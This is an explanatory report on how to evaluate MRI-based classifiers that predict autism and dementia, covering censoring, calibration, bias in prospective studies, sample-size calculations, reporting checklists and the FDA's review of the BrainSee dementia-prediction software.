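Some participants in any long study move away, fall ill, die or stop coming. Researchers know only that these people had not developed dementia by their last visit. Statisticians call such outcomes censored, and it is easy to mishandle them.

Yue and colleagues studied 112 people in ADNI's second phase who complained of memory trouble but tested normally. After three years, 11 had developed MCI, 5 had not, and 96 had no third-year scan. Among the 16 with a known outcome, 69% progressed, but the figure would be 10% if the other 96 had all stayed well. A model's apparent specificity and predictive values could vary just as much depending on what happened to the missing people.

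The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each person for as long as they are being observed. Suppose 100 people with MCI enter a study. In the first year 10 develop dementia, and then 20 drop out. In the second year 14 of the remaining 70 develop dementia.

| How researchers treat the 20 who left | Two-year risk |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 24 ÷ 80 = 30% |
| Count them as stable | 24 ÷ 100 = 24% |
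| Kaplan–Meier | 1 − (0.90 × 0.80) = 28% |

The method assumes that people who leave have the same risk as people who stay. That is doubtful in dementia research, since people who are declining may find it harder to attend visits. The method also tends to overstate the risk when many participants die, because it treats them as if they could still develop dementia.

Lu and colleagues used Kaplan–Meier curves, but only for people with at least two visits, which left out 69 of the 193 who had MCI at the start. Yin and colleagues had follow-up for 232 of their 472 people with MCI. They matched those who progressed with those who stayed stable by age and sex, leaving 71 in each group. Matching made the comparison fairer, but it fixed the rate of dementia in the sample at 50%, whatever the real rate was.

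Length of follow-up has a similar effect. Most models in the review by Vermeulen and colleagues predicted two or three years ahead, but some predicted up to eight. In the studies that only developed a model, between 16.8% and 65.6% of participants developed dementia. Accuracy in a two-year study can't be compared directly with accuracy in a five-year study. Researchers should state the follow-up period, report how many participants they lost before it ended, and account for them when calculating the results.

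### Calibration

A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still estimate every patient's risk incorrectly. Suppose a hospital tests 300 people with mild cognitive impairment and divides them into three groups of 100 by predicted risk.

| Group | Average predicted risk | Number who developed dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 10 |
| Middle | 40% | 20 |
| High | 60% | 30 |

Patients with higher predictions do develop dementia more often, and halving every prediction would not change the AUC. But a patient told their risk is 60% has a real risk of about 30%, and may make decisions about work, money or treatment based on the higher figure.

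The usual cause is a change in how common the outcome is. If nothing else differs between the two populations, researchers can correct for it:

new odds = old odds × (odds of dementia in the new population ÷ odds in the training data)

A model trained on a matched sample like the one above, where half the people developed dementia, might give a patient a predicted risk of 60%, or odds of 1.5. The corrected risk is 47% in the memory-clinic cohort described earlier, where 36.8% developed dementia within five years, and 12% in the Rotterdam population cohort, where 8.3% did.

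In practice other things do differ, so a hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes in its own patients. Researchers usually plot one against the other and report the slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Lu and colleagues checked calibration and concluded that their score is not a precise probability without further recalibration. Recalibrating is legitimate, but the recalibrated model has to be tested on different people.

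### What an external test should report

Every accuracy estimate from a new hospital needs a confidence interval, because external groups are often small. At the two ABIDE sites in *M2LG-DG*, an accuracy of 65% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points at the site with 171 people and 12 points at the site with 61.

Researchers should also give results for each site, sex, age band and ethnic group, with the number of people in each. Overall figures for autism are based mostly on boys and young men, and dementia figures from ADNI are based mostly on white graduates. If a group has too few people for a useful estimate, it is more honest to say so than to leave the group out of the table.

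Results should also include failed scans. Lu and colleagues excluded 16 of 738 people (2%) because of invalid scans, but autism studies can lose far more. In the Plymouth study, the movement filter removed 24% of autistic participants. If a clinic lost scans at that rate, a classifier that identified 80% of autistic people with usable scans would identify only 61% of all autistic people scanned.

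Finally, the model should be compared with a simple baseline on the same patients. For dementia, that is a formula based on age and cognitive test scores, which a memory clinic already has. Lu and colleagues found that a higher scan score still predicted dementia after they adjusted for age, sex and education, but they did not adjust for cognitive scores. Yin and colleagues found that the scan model alone predicted progression with an AUC of 0.745, and that adding clinical information raised it to 0.908. Clinicians need the AUC of the clinical information alone, because the difference between that and 0.908 is what the scan contributes.

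For autism, the scan-based model could be compared with one that uses only age, sex and head movement. *PsyDrift* acknowledges that its exploratory analyses don't adjust for any of these factors or for scanning site, and so can't establish that the scan improves prediction.

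## Prospective studies and evidence that patients benefit

Almost all the tests described so far used existing scans. The researchers could look up each person's diagnosis before they ran the classifier, and they often chose afterwards whom to include and where to set the threshold. In a prospective accuracy study, researchers make those choices first, then recruit patients and wait for the outcomes.

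### Making the choices before the first scan

The tool sketched earlier is for children aged 6 to 12 whose specialist assessment has left the team unsure whether they are autistic. A prospective study would invite every such child at the participating clinics, in the order they arrive. If clinicians chose the children, they would probably send those who lie still and whose parents are keen, and the results would apply only to children like them.

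The developers would supply a locked model, with its threshold and its rule for unusable scans. Before enrolling anyone, the researchers would publicly register their plan, including the outcome, the main analysis and the number of children. Readers could check whether the team had changed the threshold or switched to an outcome that looked better. Two years later, clinicians who had not seen the scan result would make the reference diagnosis. The staff running the software would not see the clinical notes.

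These rules guard against three well-known biases.

Spectrum bias occurs when the people in a study are easier to classify than the people the test is for. Comparing autistic children with typical volunteers causes it, as in the earlier example of a classifier that also flags children with ADHD. In dementia research, it also occurs when a study takes people from the two ends of a risk scale. *Screening for Alzheimer’s disease in the community using an AI-driven screening platform* (Brem, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes PREDICTOM, a European study that invites people to a clinic only if a risk model scores them above one cut-off or below another. By May 2026, 1,180 people had completed the home tests, and the model had put 189 in the higher-risk group, 202 in the lower-risk group and 789 in neither, according to Predictom's *AI-Powered Screening Tool Helps Identify People at Higher Risk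 of Dementia*. Inviting only the two extremes saves money, but a scan will probably look more accurate in those groups than it would in everybody.

Verification bias occurs when the test result affects who gets a reference diagnosis. In autism, a clinic might fully assess children with a positive scan and discharge the rest, so nobody would learn which of the discharged children were autistic. In MCI, a clinic might call back everyone with a high score but only a random quarter of those with a low one. Suppose 1,000 people have the scan, 300 of them will develop dementia, and the classifier's true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. If the clinic calculated accuracy only from the people it called back, sensitivity would appear to be about 94% and specificity about 50%.

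| | Everyone followed up | A quarter of low scores followed up |
|---|---|---|
| Developed dementia, high score | 240 | 240 |
| Developed dementia, low score | 60 | 15 |
| Stayed free of it, high score | 140 | 140 |
| Stayed free of it, low score | 560 | 140 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 94% |
| Apparent specificity | 80% | 50% |

The remedy is to follow up everyone in the same way, whatever the score.

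Incorporation bias occurs when the test result helps to decide the reference diagnosis. For example, an autism classifier might be right for 70% of children. If a team that can see its output is unsure about 20 in every 100 children and follows the classifier for those 20, the classifier will seem to be right for 76%. In a memory clinic, a doctor deciding whether a patient now has dementia can usually see the MRI. If shrinkage on the scan sways the diagnosis, a classifier that measures the same shrinkage will seem to predict dementia better than it does. PREDICTOM has a version of this problem. Its reference standard is amyloid in a PET scan or spinal fluid, but for participants who can have neither test, Brem and colleagues plan to use p-tau217 in the blood, which is also one of the markers they are testing.

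### How many patients a study needs

Only people with the outcome count towards an estimate of sensitivity, so the calculation starts with them:

number with the outcome = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

Estimating an expected sensitivity of 73% to within 5 points either way requires 3.84 × 0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 0.0025, or about 303 people who develop dementia. If 30% of patients with MCI develop dementia within the study period, researchers have to enrol about 1,010 to get 303. The 707 who do not develop dementia would give a margin of about 3 points either way for specificity.

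| Group | Share with the outcome | Number to enrol | Number if a fifth drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCI, as in the example | 30% | 1,010 | 1,263 |
| MCI, at the five-year rate in the clinic cohort described earlier | 36.8% | 824 | 1,030 |
| MCI, at the Rotterdam population rate | 8.3% | 3,651 | 4,564 |
| Children at a specialist autism clinic | 50% | 606 | 758 |

Enrolling extra people makes up for the number who drop out, but it does not correct the bias that results if those who are declining are more likely to leave. Each subgroup needs its own sample size calculation. If a fifth of the autistic children at the clinic are girls, the study needs about 3,030 children to estimate sensitivity in girls to within 5 percentage points.

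Existing studies are much smaller. In the Beijing study described earlier, 57 people with MCI were known to have developed dementia, so its 86% sensitivity has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

PREDICTOM's planners used the same formula. They assumed a sensitivity of 80% and that 40% of the people who reach the clinic would have Alzheimer's disease, so they needed 246 ÷ 0.4, or 615 people. If only 25% have the disease, the margin of error with 615 people would be more than 6 points.

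### Babies with an autistic brother or sister

The best-known prospective studies of brain scans and autism follow babies who have an older autistic sibling. About one in five of these babies turn out to be autistic, so researchers can scan a few hundred before any sign appears and expect several dozen diagnoses. Two 2017 papers from the Infant Brain Imaging Study, a North American network, attracted wide attention.

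A study by Hazlett and colleagues in *Nature* followed 106 babies with an autistic sibling and 42 without. In the babies who were later diagnosed, the surface of the cortex grew unusually fast between 6 and 12 months of age. The team then trained a neural network on structural scans from those two ages. Among 179 babies with an autistic sibling, it flagged 30 of the 34 who had a diagnosis at 24 months and 7 of the 145 who did not, a sensitivity of 88% and a positive predictive value of 81%.

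In *Science Translational Medicine*, Emerson and colleagues reported a classifier based on functional connectivity recorded while 59 six-month-old babies slept. It identified 9 of the 11 babies who were later diagnosed with autism and produced no false positives among the other 48.

These designs avoid some problems of ABIDE. The babies who did not become autistic came from the same kind of family as those who did, and the researchers collected the scans before anyone could know the diagnosis. But only the scanning was prospective. Both teams built their classifiers after the outcomes were known and tested them by cross-validation on the same babies, so neither study had a locked model. The numbers are also tiny, so the 95% interval for 9 out of 11 runs from about 50% to 95%. Some siblings receive a diagnosis only after 24 months, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct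 predictions.

Replication has been partial. Also in 2017, Shen and colleagues from the same network reported on 343 babies, 47 of whom were later diagnosed with autism. They confirmed an earlier finding that these babies had extra fluid around the brain at six months, but the fluid predicted diagnosis with only 69% accuracy. The network later set out to repeat the early-prediction work in new babies, but nine years after the 2017 studies, no published study seems to have tested either of the two better-known classifiers on babies whose data were not used to build it.

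Even if the 2017 figures for Hazlett and colleagues' classifier held, they would apply to babies with an autistic sibling. At the US prevalence of 3.2%, only about 38% of the classifier's positive results would be correct.

### Prospective studies of dementia risk

PREDICTOM, the largest current European study of this kind, plans to enrol 4,000 people aged 50 or over in seven countries, all with a risk factor such as worry about their memory, a parent or sibling with dementia, or high blood pressure. They take cognitive tests at home and post samples of saliva and finger-prick blood. The 615 people chosen for clinic visits have an MRI, an EEG and further blood tests before a PET scan or lumbar puncture.

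The risk model that chooses them is better designed than many of the MCI models described earlier. Its developers are training it on about 350,000 people in UK Biobank, 9,165 of whom developed dementia, and plan to test it on a Norwegian population study. They also account for participants who die before dementia could develop.

But PREDICTOM will not show whether a scan can predict dementia in people with MCI. It excludes anyone who already has an MCI diagnosis, and its outcome is current brain amyloid. Brem and colleagues call the lack of follow-up the study's main limitation, because they can't test whether the model predicts later decline.

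Predictom has also not reported any accuracy results. A conference abstract, *Prediction of Alzheimer's disease using an AI driven screening platform*, has "interim results" in its subtitle, but its results paragraph describes an analysis still to come. In October 2026, Predictom announced that adding cognitive scores, adjusted for age, sex and education, had raised the number of people the model classed as higher-risk by 28%. The team has yet to check the model against Alzheimer's biomarkers, and if the extra people turn out to be healthy, the change will have made the model worse.

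Recruitment is also behind. The number of participants who had completed the first stage rose from 832 in November 2025 to 1,180 in May 2026. At that pace, PREDICTOM would have roughly 2,200 when it ends in October 2027, although recruitment may speed up because two of the seven countries had not yet started recruiting in November 2025.

Members of the same consortium have also reported an MRI classifier. According to Predictom's *What If Your MRI Knows More Than Your Doctor Can See?*, published on 1 December 2026, they extracted 2,970 measurements of blood flow, shape and texture from the scans of 418 people and classified each person as unimpaired, having MCI or having dementia, with about 78% accuracy. PREDICTOM excludes people with dementia, so at least the participants with dementia presumably came from another collection.

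The article calls it "even more reassuring" that the most informative measurements came from the hippocampus, the amygdala and other regions that Alzheimer's disease is known to affect, and concludes that the algorithm was not finding random patterns. This argument again relies on agreement with what was already known, and a match was likely because several of the 26 regions measured are among those most affected by the disease. To its credit, the article also states that the study does not show the software can predict Alzheimer's disease or improve patients' outcomes.

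Bio-Hermes, a prospective study in the United States, compared blood and digital tests with amyloid measurements in about 1,000 people aged 60 to 85. Mohs and colleagues published the main findings in 2024. The study did not evaluate MRI classifiers.

The literature therefore appears to contain no prospective test of a locked MRI classifier that predicts dementia in consecutive memory-clinic patients. Zahran and colleagues similarly judged that nobody has tested the scan-free forecasts by Fogel and colleagues prospectively in a clinic or compared them with doctors' own decisions.

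### From an accurate result to a better decision

An accurate test helps a patient only if someone acts on the result and the action does some good. The usual next step after an accuracy study is a change-in-management study, in which doctors record their diagnosis, their confidence in it and their plan for the patient, then see the test result and record all three again.

In the largest study of this kind in dementia care, the US IDEAS study of amyloid PET (Rabinovici and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2019), doctors changed their plan for 60.2% of 6,905 patients with MCI after seeing the scan. A changed plan is not always a better one. In a later analysis, the researchers compared patients who had the scan with similar patients who had not. Over the following year, 24.0% of those who had the scan were admitted to hospital, against 25.1% of the others, a relative reduction of about 4.5%, which fell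 short of the study's 10% target.

Stroke software shows the same gap between accuracy and benefit. Zahran and colleagues describe a four-hospital trial of a program that finds blocked arteries on a scan and alerts the treatment team. The hospitals adopted the program one at a time, in random order. Among 243 patients, clot removal began 11 minutes sooner with the program, but the trial did not establish whether patients recovered better. In a separate prospective study, software that flagged bleeding in the brain did not speed up scan reporting.

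### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial can show how a new test affects patients because chance alone decides who gets it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's ordinary breast screening programme to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other group, AI software marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read each X-ray.

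The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning cancer that screening had not found and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This outcome includes cancers that screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI method would pass if its rate was no more than 20% above the control group's. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The method passed because the top of that interval is below 1.20, but the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

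Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000 women, so most of the 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. The European panel considers finding them a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help to settle whether it is.

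*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found no drop in cancer detection. The last woman joined in December 2022 and the final results appeared in January 2026, so even a quick trial of a screening test takes years.

### A trial for autism or MCI

No comparable trial of a brain-scan classifier seems to exist for either condition. Prospective accuracy studies supported the devices that the US regulator has authorised to help diagnose autism, but the devices do not use brain scans.

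Such a trial could be much smaller than the Swedish one, because autism and dementia are common among the people who would take part, whereas interval cancers affected fewer than 2 women in 1,000. Suppose half of the children with uncertain diagnoses in a clinic now get a correct diagnosis within six months, and the developers hope to raise that to 60%. A trial of about 770 children would have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. Half of the children would be randomly assigned to have the classifier's result added to their assessment. After two years, a panel that did not know which children had the result would judge which early diagnoses had been correct.

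Choosing an outcome for MCI is harder because no treatment yet depends on a person's three-year risk. A trial might measure whether patients made legal, financial and care plans before they lost the ability to do so, or how often they had emergency hospital admissions.

A trial would also have to measure the harm from wrong results. In the study of 1,010 people with MCI, a sensitivity and specificity of 73% would mean flagging 221 of the 303 who develop dementia, missing 82, and wrongly warning 191 others.

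| | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | Therapy the child doesn't need, and delay in finding the real cause, such as a language disorder | Loss of support at school or a place in the queue, and parents who stop seeking help |
| MCI | Distress, early retirement or giving up driving, and further tests such as a lumbar puncture | Plans left too late, and perhaps a missed chance of drugs that doctors give only at an early stage |

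Brem and colleagues note that telling people they are at "high risk" has ethical and psychological implications, even in a research study. Green and colleagues reported some reassuring evidence in 2009, from a trial with 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's disease. Those who learned the result of a gene test for Alzheimer's risk were, on average, no more anxious or depressed over the following year than those who did not. But the participants had no symptoms and received genetic counselling. Being told that dementia is likely within three years could be much more distressing for someone whose memory is already failing.

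### Checklists for each stage

Researchers have written separate checklists for the stages between building a model and running a trial.

| Checklist | Stage | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Building a prediction model or testing its accuracy | Reporting the study |
| PROBAST+AI | The same | Judging the study's quality and risk of bias |
| STARD-AI | Testing diagnostic accuracy against a reference standard | Reporting the study |
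| DECIDE-AI | First small-scale use with real clinicians and patients | Reporting the study |
| SPIRIT-AI | Planning a trial | Writing the protocol |
| CONSORT-AI | Completing a randomised trial | Reporting the results |

For most autism and MCI classifiers, the relevant reporting guideline is now TRIPOD+AI. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items. Researchers should state the model's intended purpose and users, justify the number of participants, describe any blinding, give registration details, explain how they chose thresholds, and report performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups. They should also provide the model itself, as a formula or code, so that others can test it. Collins and colleagues avoid calling this work validation, writing, "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model".

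A paper can meet every item on Collins and colleagues' checklist and still describe a bad study. They say that the checklist does not measure quality and refer readers to PROBAST, which Moons, Damen and colleagues have since updated in *PROBAST+AI* (2025). The new version has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, grouped into four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis.

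STARD-AI, published in 2025, is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, so it would suit an autism classifier that developers had already locked. DECIDE-AI is for studies in which clinicians first use a tool on real patients, when safety and how people use the software matter as much as accuracy. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* adds 15 items to the standard checklist for trial protocols.

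Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, add 14 items for reports of finished trials. Two are especially relevant to brain scans. Researchers should report which patients they excluded and which scans they excluded for poor quality, so that readers can see whether children were left out because they moved. They should also analyse the software's errors, or explain why they did not.

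Neither TRIPOD+AI nor CONSORT-AI has an item requiring an explanation map or addressing whether a map agrees with earlier research. The CONSORT-AI glossary mentions such maps as one form of software output. If clinicians in a trial saw a map, the researchers would have to describe it, state what expertise or training clinicians needed to understand it, and explain how it contributed to the clinicians' decisions. The researchers could also measure the map's effect by randomly assigning patients to three groups: usual care, care with the classifier's score, and care with both the score and the map.

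## What the US regulator has required

Researchers can publish a classifier without following any of these checklists, but a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell one to American clinics. The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or predict a disease. In January 2024 it authorised BrainSee, which uses an MRI scan to help predict dementia in people with MCI, and published its reasons.

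### Three routes to market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only meet general rules, and class II devices must also meet "special controls" written for their type. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, for which the company must supply its own evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. Any device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, however little risk it carries, until the FDA decides otherwise (Federal Register, 2022).

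A device can leave class III in two ways. If a similar device is already legally on the market, the company can file a 510(k), arguing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to that device, which is called the predicate. If no such device exists, the company can request a De Novo classification. The FDA then decides whether controls short of premarket approval would give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If so, it writes the special controls, and the new device can serve as a predicate for later ones.

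The FDA approves class III devices, clears 510(k) submissions and grants De Novo requests. Companies and reporters often mix up these terms. Darmiyan (2025), the maker of BrainSee, calls its product "FDA-approved", although it came through the De Novo route.

The FDA had also given BrainSee a breakthrough designation in 2021, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears AI that predicts Alzheimer’s progression from an MRI scan*. The designation gives companies earlier advice and faster review for devices that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious conditions. To qualify, a company needs to show only a reasonable expectation that its device could work. The FDA received the De Novo request for BrainSee in September 2022, so it granted the designation before it had reviewed the main evidence. Most of the more than 1,000 devices with this designation had not reached the market by 2025.

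The regulatory route also depends on what the company claims its software does. In a letter to the Korean company Neurophet, FDA (2026) classified the company's AQUA AD Plus software as a "medical image management and processing system". Makers of software in that category can offer measurements of a brain structure without having to show that the measurements predict anything. A hospital that uses such a measurement to forecast dementia is relying on evidence that was not part of the clearance.

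### How Darmiyan tested BrainSee

The FDA's decision summary, republished by the medical-software firm Innolitics as *BrainSee*, describes a program into which a doctor enters a standard structural MRI, the patient's age and sex, and two cognitive scores. The scores are the Mini-Mental State Examination and the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes, which rates memory, judgement and everyday functioning. Darmiyan calls its imaging technology "Virtual Microscope", but the only image measurements the FDA lists are tissue volumes.

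BrainSee scores patients from 0 to 100 on whether they more closely resemble people with amnestic MCI who developed Alzheimer's dementia within five years or those who did not. A score above 50 counts as a prediction of dementia. The scale measures similarity, so a score of 80 does not mean an 80% risk. Patients with scores near 50 resemble both groups, and the FDA suggests doctors may want to re-examine them later.

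The intended-use statement for BrainSee covers people aged 55 to 95 whom a doctor has already diagnosed with amnestic MCI. It gives a period and defines the outcome, as a good statement should, and it bars doctors from using BrainSee by itself or to diagnose MCI. It describes BrainSee as helping to assess how likely the patient is to progress, but doesn't name a decision that the score should inform.

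Darmiyan retrospectively tested the software on records from 27 North American sites, using a threshold fixed in advance. At every visit, a panel of clinicians had diagnosed each person with either amnestic MCI or Alzheimer's dementia, and three physicians confirmed the final labels.

| | BrainSee predicted dementia | BrainSee predicted no dementia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed Alzheimer's dementia within five years | 86 | 32 | 118 |
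| Did not | 3 | 77 | 80 |
| Total | 89 | 109 | 198 |

The goal was for both sensitivity and specificity to exceed 70%. Sensitivity was 72.9%, with a 95% interval of 64.9% to 80.9%, so the true value could be below the goal. Specificity was 96.3%, with an interval of 92.1% to 100%. The software wrongly flagged three people, so the true specificity can't be 100%. A method better suited to small counts gives an interval of about 89% to 99%.

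Balanced accuracy was 84.6%, higher than that of the MCI classifiers described earlier. The best classifier that Wen and colleagues tested on their locked ADNI set reached about 76% using MRI alone. The cognitive scores and the selection of the 198 people may each explain part of the difference.

### The 209 people left out

Another 209 people at the same sites met the selection criteria, but Darmiyan left them out because nobody knew whether they had developed dementia within five years. Most had not completed five years of follow-up. Some had joined late, and others had withdrawn, missed visits or lost touch. The study excluded slightly more than half of the 407 eligible people.

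These exclusions distort the results because conversion to dementia can be confirmed sooner than stability. A person who developed dementia after one year counted as a converter immediately, while someone who was still free of dementia after four years and then moved house was excluded. The rule therefore removed mostly people who had been stable for as long as researchers had followed them, which raised the share of converters in the sample to 60%. If all 209 excluded people had stayed free of dementia, the share would have been 118 out of 407, or 29%.

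The rule may also have inflated specificity. The 80 non-converters were well enough to keep attending visits for five years, and their scans and test scores may have looked healthier than those of people who dropped out. If 160 of the missing people would not have developed dementia and BrainSee would have cleared 85% of them, overall specificity would have been 89%.

The results also do not cover people whose only impairment is in memory, who may also be diagnosed with amnestic MCI, because everyone in the study had impairment in at least two cognitive domains. Darmiyan excluded anyone with a stroke, a seizure disorder or damage to a critical memory structure, and anyone whose scan was poor. The labels had no category for people who developed another type of dementia or whose cognition returned to normal. In the Hisayama study, 31% of MCI cases had returned to normal after five years.

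### Predictive values outside the study

In its decision, the FDA cited a positive predictive value of 97% as support for BrainSee. That figure is correct for the study, in which 86 of the 89 people flagged developed dementia, but 60% of the whole study group developed it. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to groups in which a smaller share of people develop dementia.

| Group | Developed dementia within five years | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
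|---|---|---|---|
| BrainSee study | 59.6% | 97% | 71% |
| Memory-clinic cohort described earlier | 36.8% | 92% | 86% |
| Assumed rate | 30% | 89% | 89% |
| Rotterdam population cohort | 8.3% | 64% | 98% |

For a patient whose risk is 30%, a positive result would raise it to 89% and a negative result would lower it to 11%, which would be very useful in a memory clinic. However, the calculation depends heavily on specificity, which was estimated from only three false positives. If the true specificity were 89%, a positive result would raise the risk to only 74%.

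The FDA wrote that BrainSee "can accurately identify most patients who will not progress", and in the study it did clear 77 of the 80 people who did not progress to dementia. But its negative predictive value was much less impressive, as 32 of the 109 people it cleared (29%) developed dementia within five years.

Darmiyan points out that any licensed physician can prescribe BrainSee, including in primary care "at the point of first contact". People with memory complaints in primary care usually have a lower risk than people at a specialist clinic, so a larger share of their positive results would be false. Many would also not yet have the diagnosis of amnestic MCI that the intended-use statement requires.

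### Cognitive scores as input and outcome

BrainSee has the same circularity as many of the MCI models that Vermeulen and colleagues reviewed. The study's 1984 criteria for Alzheimer's dementia require doctors to establish dementia by clinical examination and document it with the Mini-Mental State Examination or a similar test.

The Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes runs from 0 to 18, with higher scores meaning greater impairment, and scores from 4.5 to 9 usually correspond to mild dementia. A person with MCI who starts at 4 is half a point below that range, while a person who starts at 1 is 3.5 points below it. Doctors can tell from these scores, without a brain scan, that the first person has the higher risk.

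Using these scores is legitimate, because a prognostic tool should use whatever predicts the outcome and the doctor already has the scores. But the FDA's summary reports only the combined program's performance, so the scan's contribution is unknown. Darmiyan could measure it by testing a model that uses only age, sex and the two cognitive scores on the same 198 people and comparing the results. If that model had a balanced accuracy of 82%, the scan would have added less than three percentage points.

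Age explains little of BrainSee's performance. The share of people who developed dementia rose from 33% in the youngest group to 81% in the oldest, but flagging everyone aged 75 or over would have been right for only 62% of the 198 people. Flagging everyone would have been right for 60%, and BrainSee was right for 82%. The cognitive scores could explain more of its performance than age does, since clinical information greatly improved Yin and colleagues' scan model.

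The FDA authorised a prognostic formula that includes a scan, so BrainSee is weak evidence that an MRI measurement alone can serve as a biomarker for future dementia.

### Why the FDA granted it

The FDA accepted the shortfall in sensitivity because people with MCI who receive a falsely reassuring score are likely to stay in follow-up anyway, and because Darmiyan had tuned the software to avoid false alarms, which can expose patients to stress, unnecessary tests and drug side effects. The FDA concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks, but acknowledged a "moderate level of uncertainty" about the benefits.

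The argument about follow-up holds if doctors treat a low score as extra information and keep seeing the patient as before, but it is weaker if they use the score to choose a treatment. Darmiyan argues that about 40% of people with amnestic MCI and amyloid in the brain stay stable for at least five years or return to normal, and that these people are unlikely to benefit from anti-amyloid drugs. If a doctor withheld such a drug because of a low score, a patient with a false negative could go without it. BrainSee missed 27% of the people who developed dementia.

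In usability testing, fifteen doctors trained in neurology, geriatrics, psychiatry, family practice or internal medicine used the software in simulated consultations. Most completed all eight critical tasks, but there were three errors in which a user misunderstood either the score or who it was for. The FDA relied on the labelling to reduce the risk of such errors. Darmiyan supplies a user manual and an interpretation guide for physicians, and a separate guide for patients and caregivers.

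About 90% of the people tested were white. Seven patients were Black, seven were Asian and five were multiracial, and nine of these 19 developed dementia. Missing one more of those nine cases would lower the measured sensitivity by 11 percentage points, so the study can't show whether BrainSee works equally well in these groups.

### The study after authorisation

The FDA let Darmiyan sell BrainSee before filling that gap, but required a study after it went on sale. The study must cover patients the first one under-represented, including Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, people with less education, people with other illnesses, and people treated in community settings. Darmiyan must measure how well the software predicts dementia in ordinary practice and find out what happened to patients with false results, including their treatment and any harm.

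The last requirement is unusual and valuable because accuracy studies rarely follow the consequences of a mistake. But it doesn't call for a randomised comparison of patients with and without a score, so meeting it can't show that BrainSee improves outcomes.

Darmiyan announced in May 2025 that the FDA had approved its plan for the seven-year study. If the study began then, it will finish in 2032, eight years after doctors could first prescribe the test. Some delay is unavoidable because the outcome takes five years to confirm.

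Darmiyan is working with existing collections, including ADNI, the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center and a study of health disparities in ageing, and with community clinics and hospitals. Existing records would save time, but adding more of ADNI's mostly white and highly educated volunteers would do little to fill the gap. If Darmiyan used any of these people to develop BrainSee, it would have to exclude them from the test.

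The size of each subgroup matters more than the total. Darmiyan's first study included three Black patients who developed dementia. By the earlier calculation, if 30% of Black patients developed dementia, Darmiyan would need about 1,010 Black patients with complete follow-up to estimate sensitivity in that group to within 5 points.

The FDA can order postmarket surveillance studies under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *522 postmarket surveillance studies* lists four grounds for an order, including that a device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences and that the device is expected to have significant use in children. The second ground would cover an autism classifier. The public can look up required studies by manufacturer or device in FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database*.

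Companies must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. These reports are best at catching sudden failures. A doctor whose patient develops dementia four years after a reassuring score may never connect the two, so a planned study is much more likely to find such errors.

### The rules BrainSee created

When the FDA granted the De Novo request, it created a device type called "prognostic assessment software of mild cognitive impairment" and wrote special controls for it. It had done the same for autism in 2021, after a request from the company Cognoa, and the two sets of controls are similar.

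| | Autism diagnosis aids for children | Software that predicts decline from MCI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical results | Sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, judged against a reference diagnosis | Accuracy, precision and reproducibility, judged against a clinically relevant reference standard |
| Test data | Collected under the expected conditions of use | The same, and also independent of the training data and representative of patients in ordinary practice |
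| After launch | No specific requirement | Surveillance, unless the FDA decides it is unnecessary |
| Software | Testing, hazard analysis, a detailed description of the algorithm and a cybersecurity assessment | Testing, hazard analysis and a detailed description of the algorithm, its inputs and its outputs |
| Users | Evidence that they can use it safely and correctly | Evidence that they can use it correctly and interpret its output |
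| Labelling | Test results, how the cut-offs were chosen, and a statement that it is not a stand-alone diagnostic | Test results, the training population, groups in which it may not work, a statement that it is not a stand-alone tool, and information for patients |

The requirement for independent test data would rule out most of the MCI studies described earlier. Vermeulen and colleagues found that 47 of the 62 had developed a model and tested it only internally. The requirement for representative data is less strict than it appears. BrainSee met it with a test group that was 90% white, because the FDA also counts data collected after launch.

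Neither set of rules mentions explanation maps or agreement with earlier neuroscience. The closest requirement is the detailed description of the algorithm, which must explain how the software works but need not show which brain regions contributed to a particular score. A developer could include a map in an application, but it would not replace any item in the table.

Showing the map to doctors might even add to the work. The autism rules require labelling that helps doctors interpret all of a device's outputs, presumably including a map on the results page. The company would then have to explain what a highlighted region means for the patient and show that users understood it. Three errors with BrainSee's single number suggest this would be difficult.

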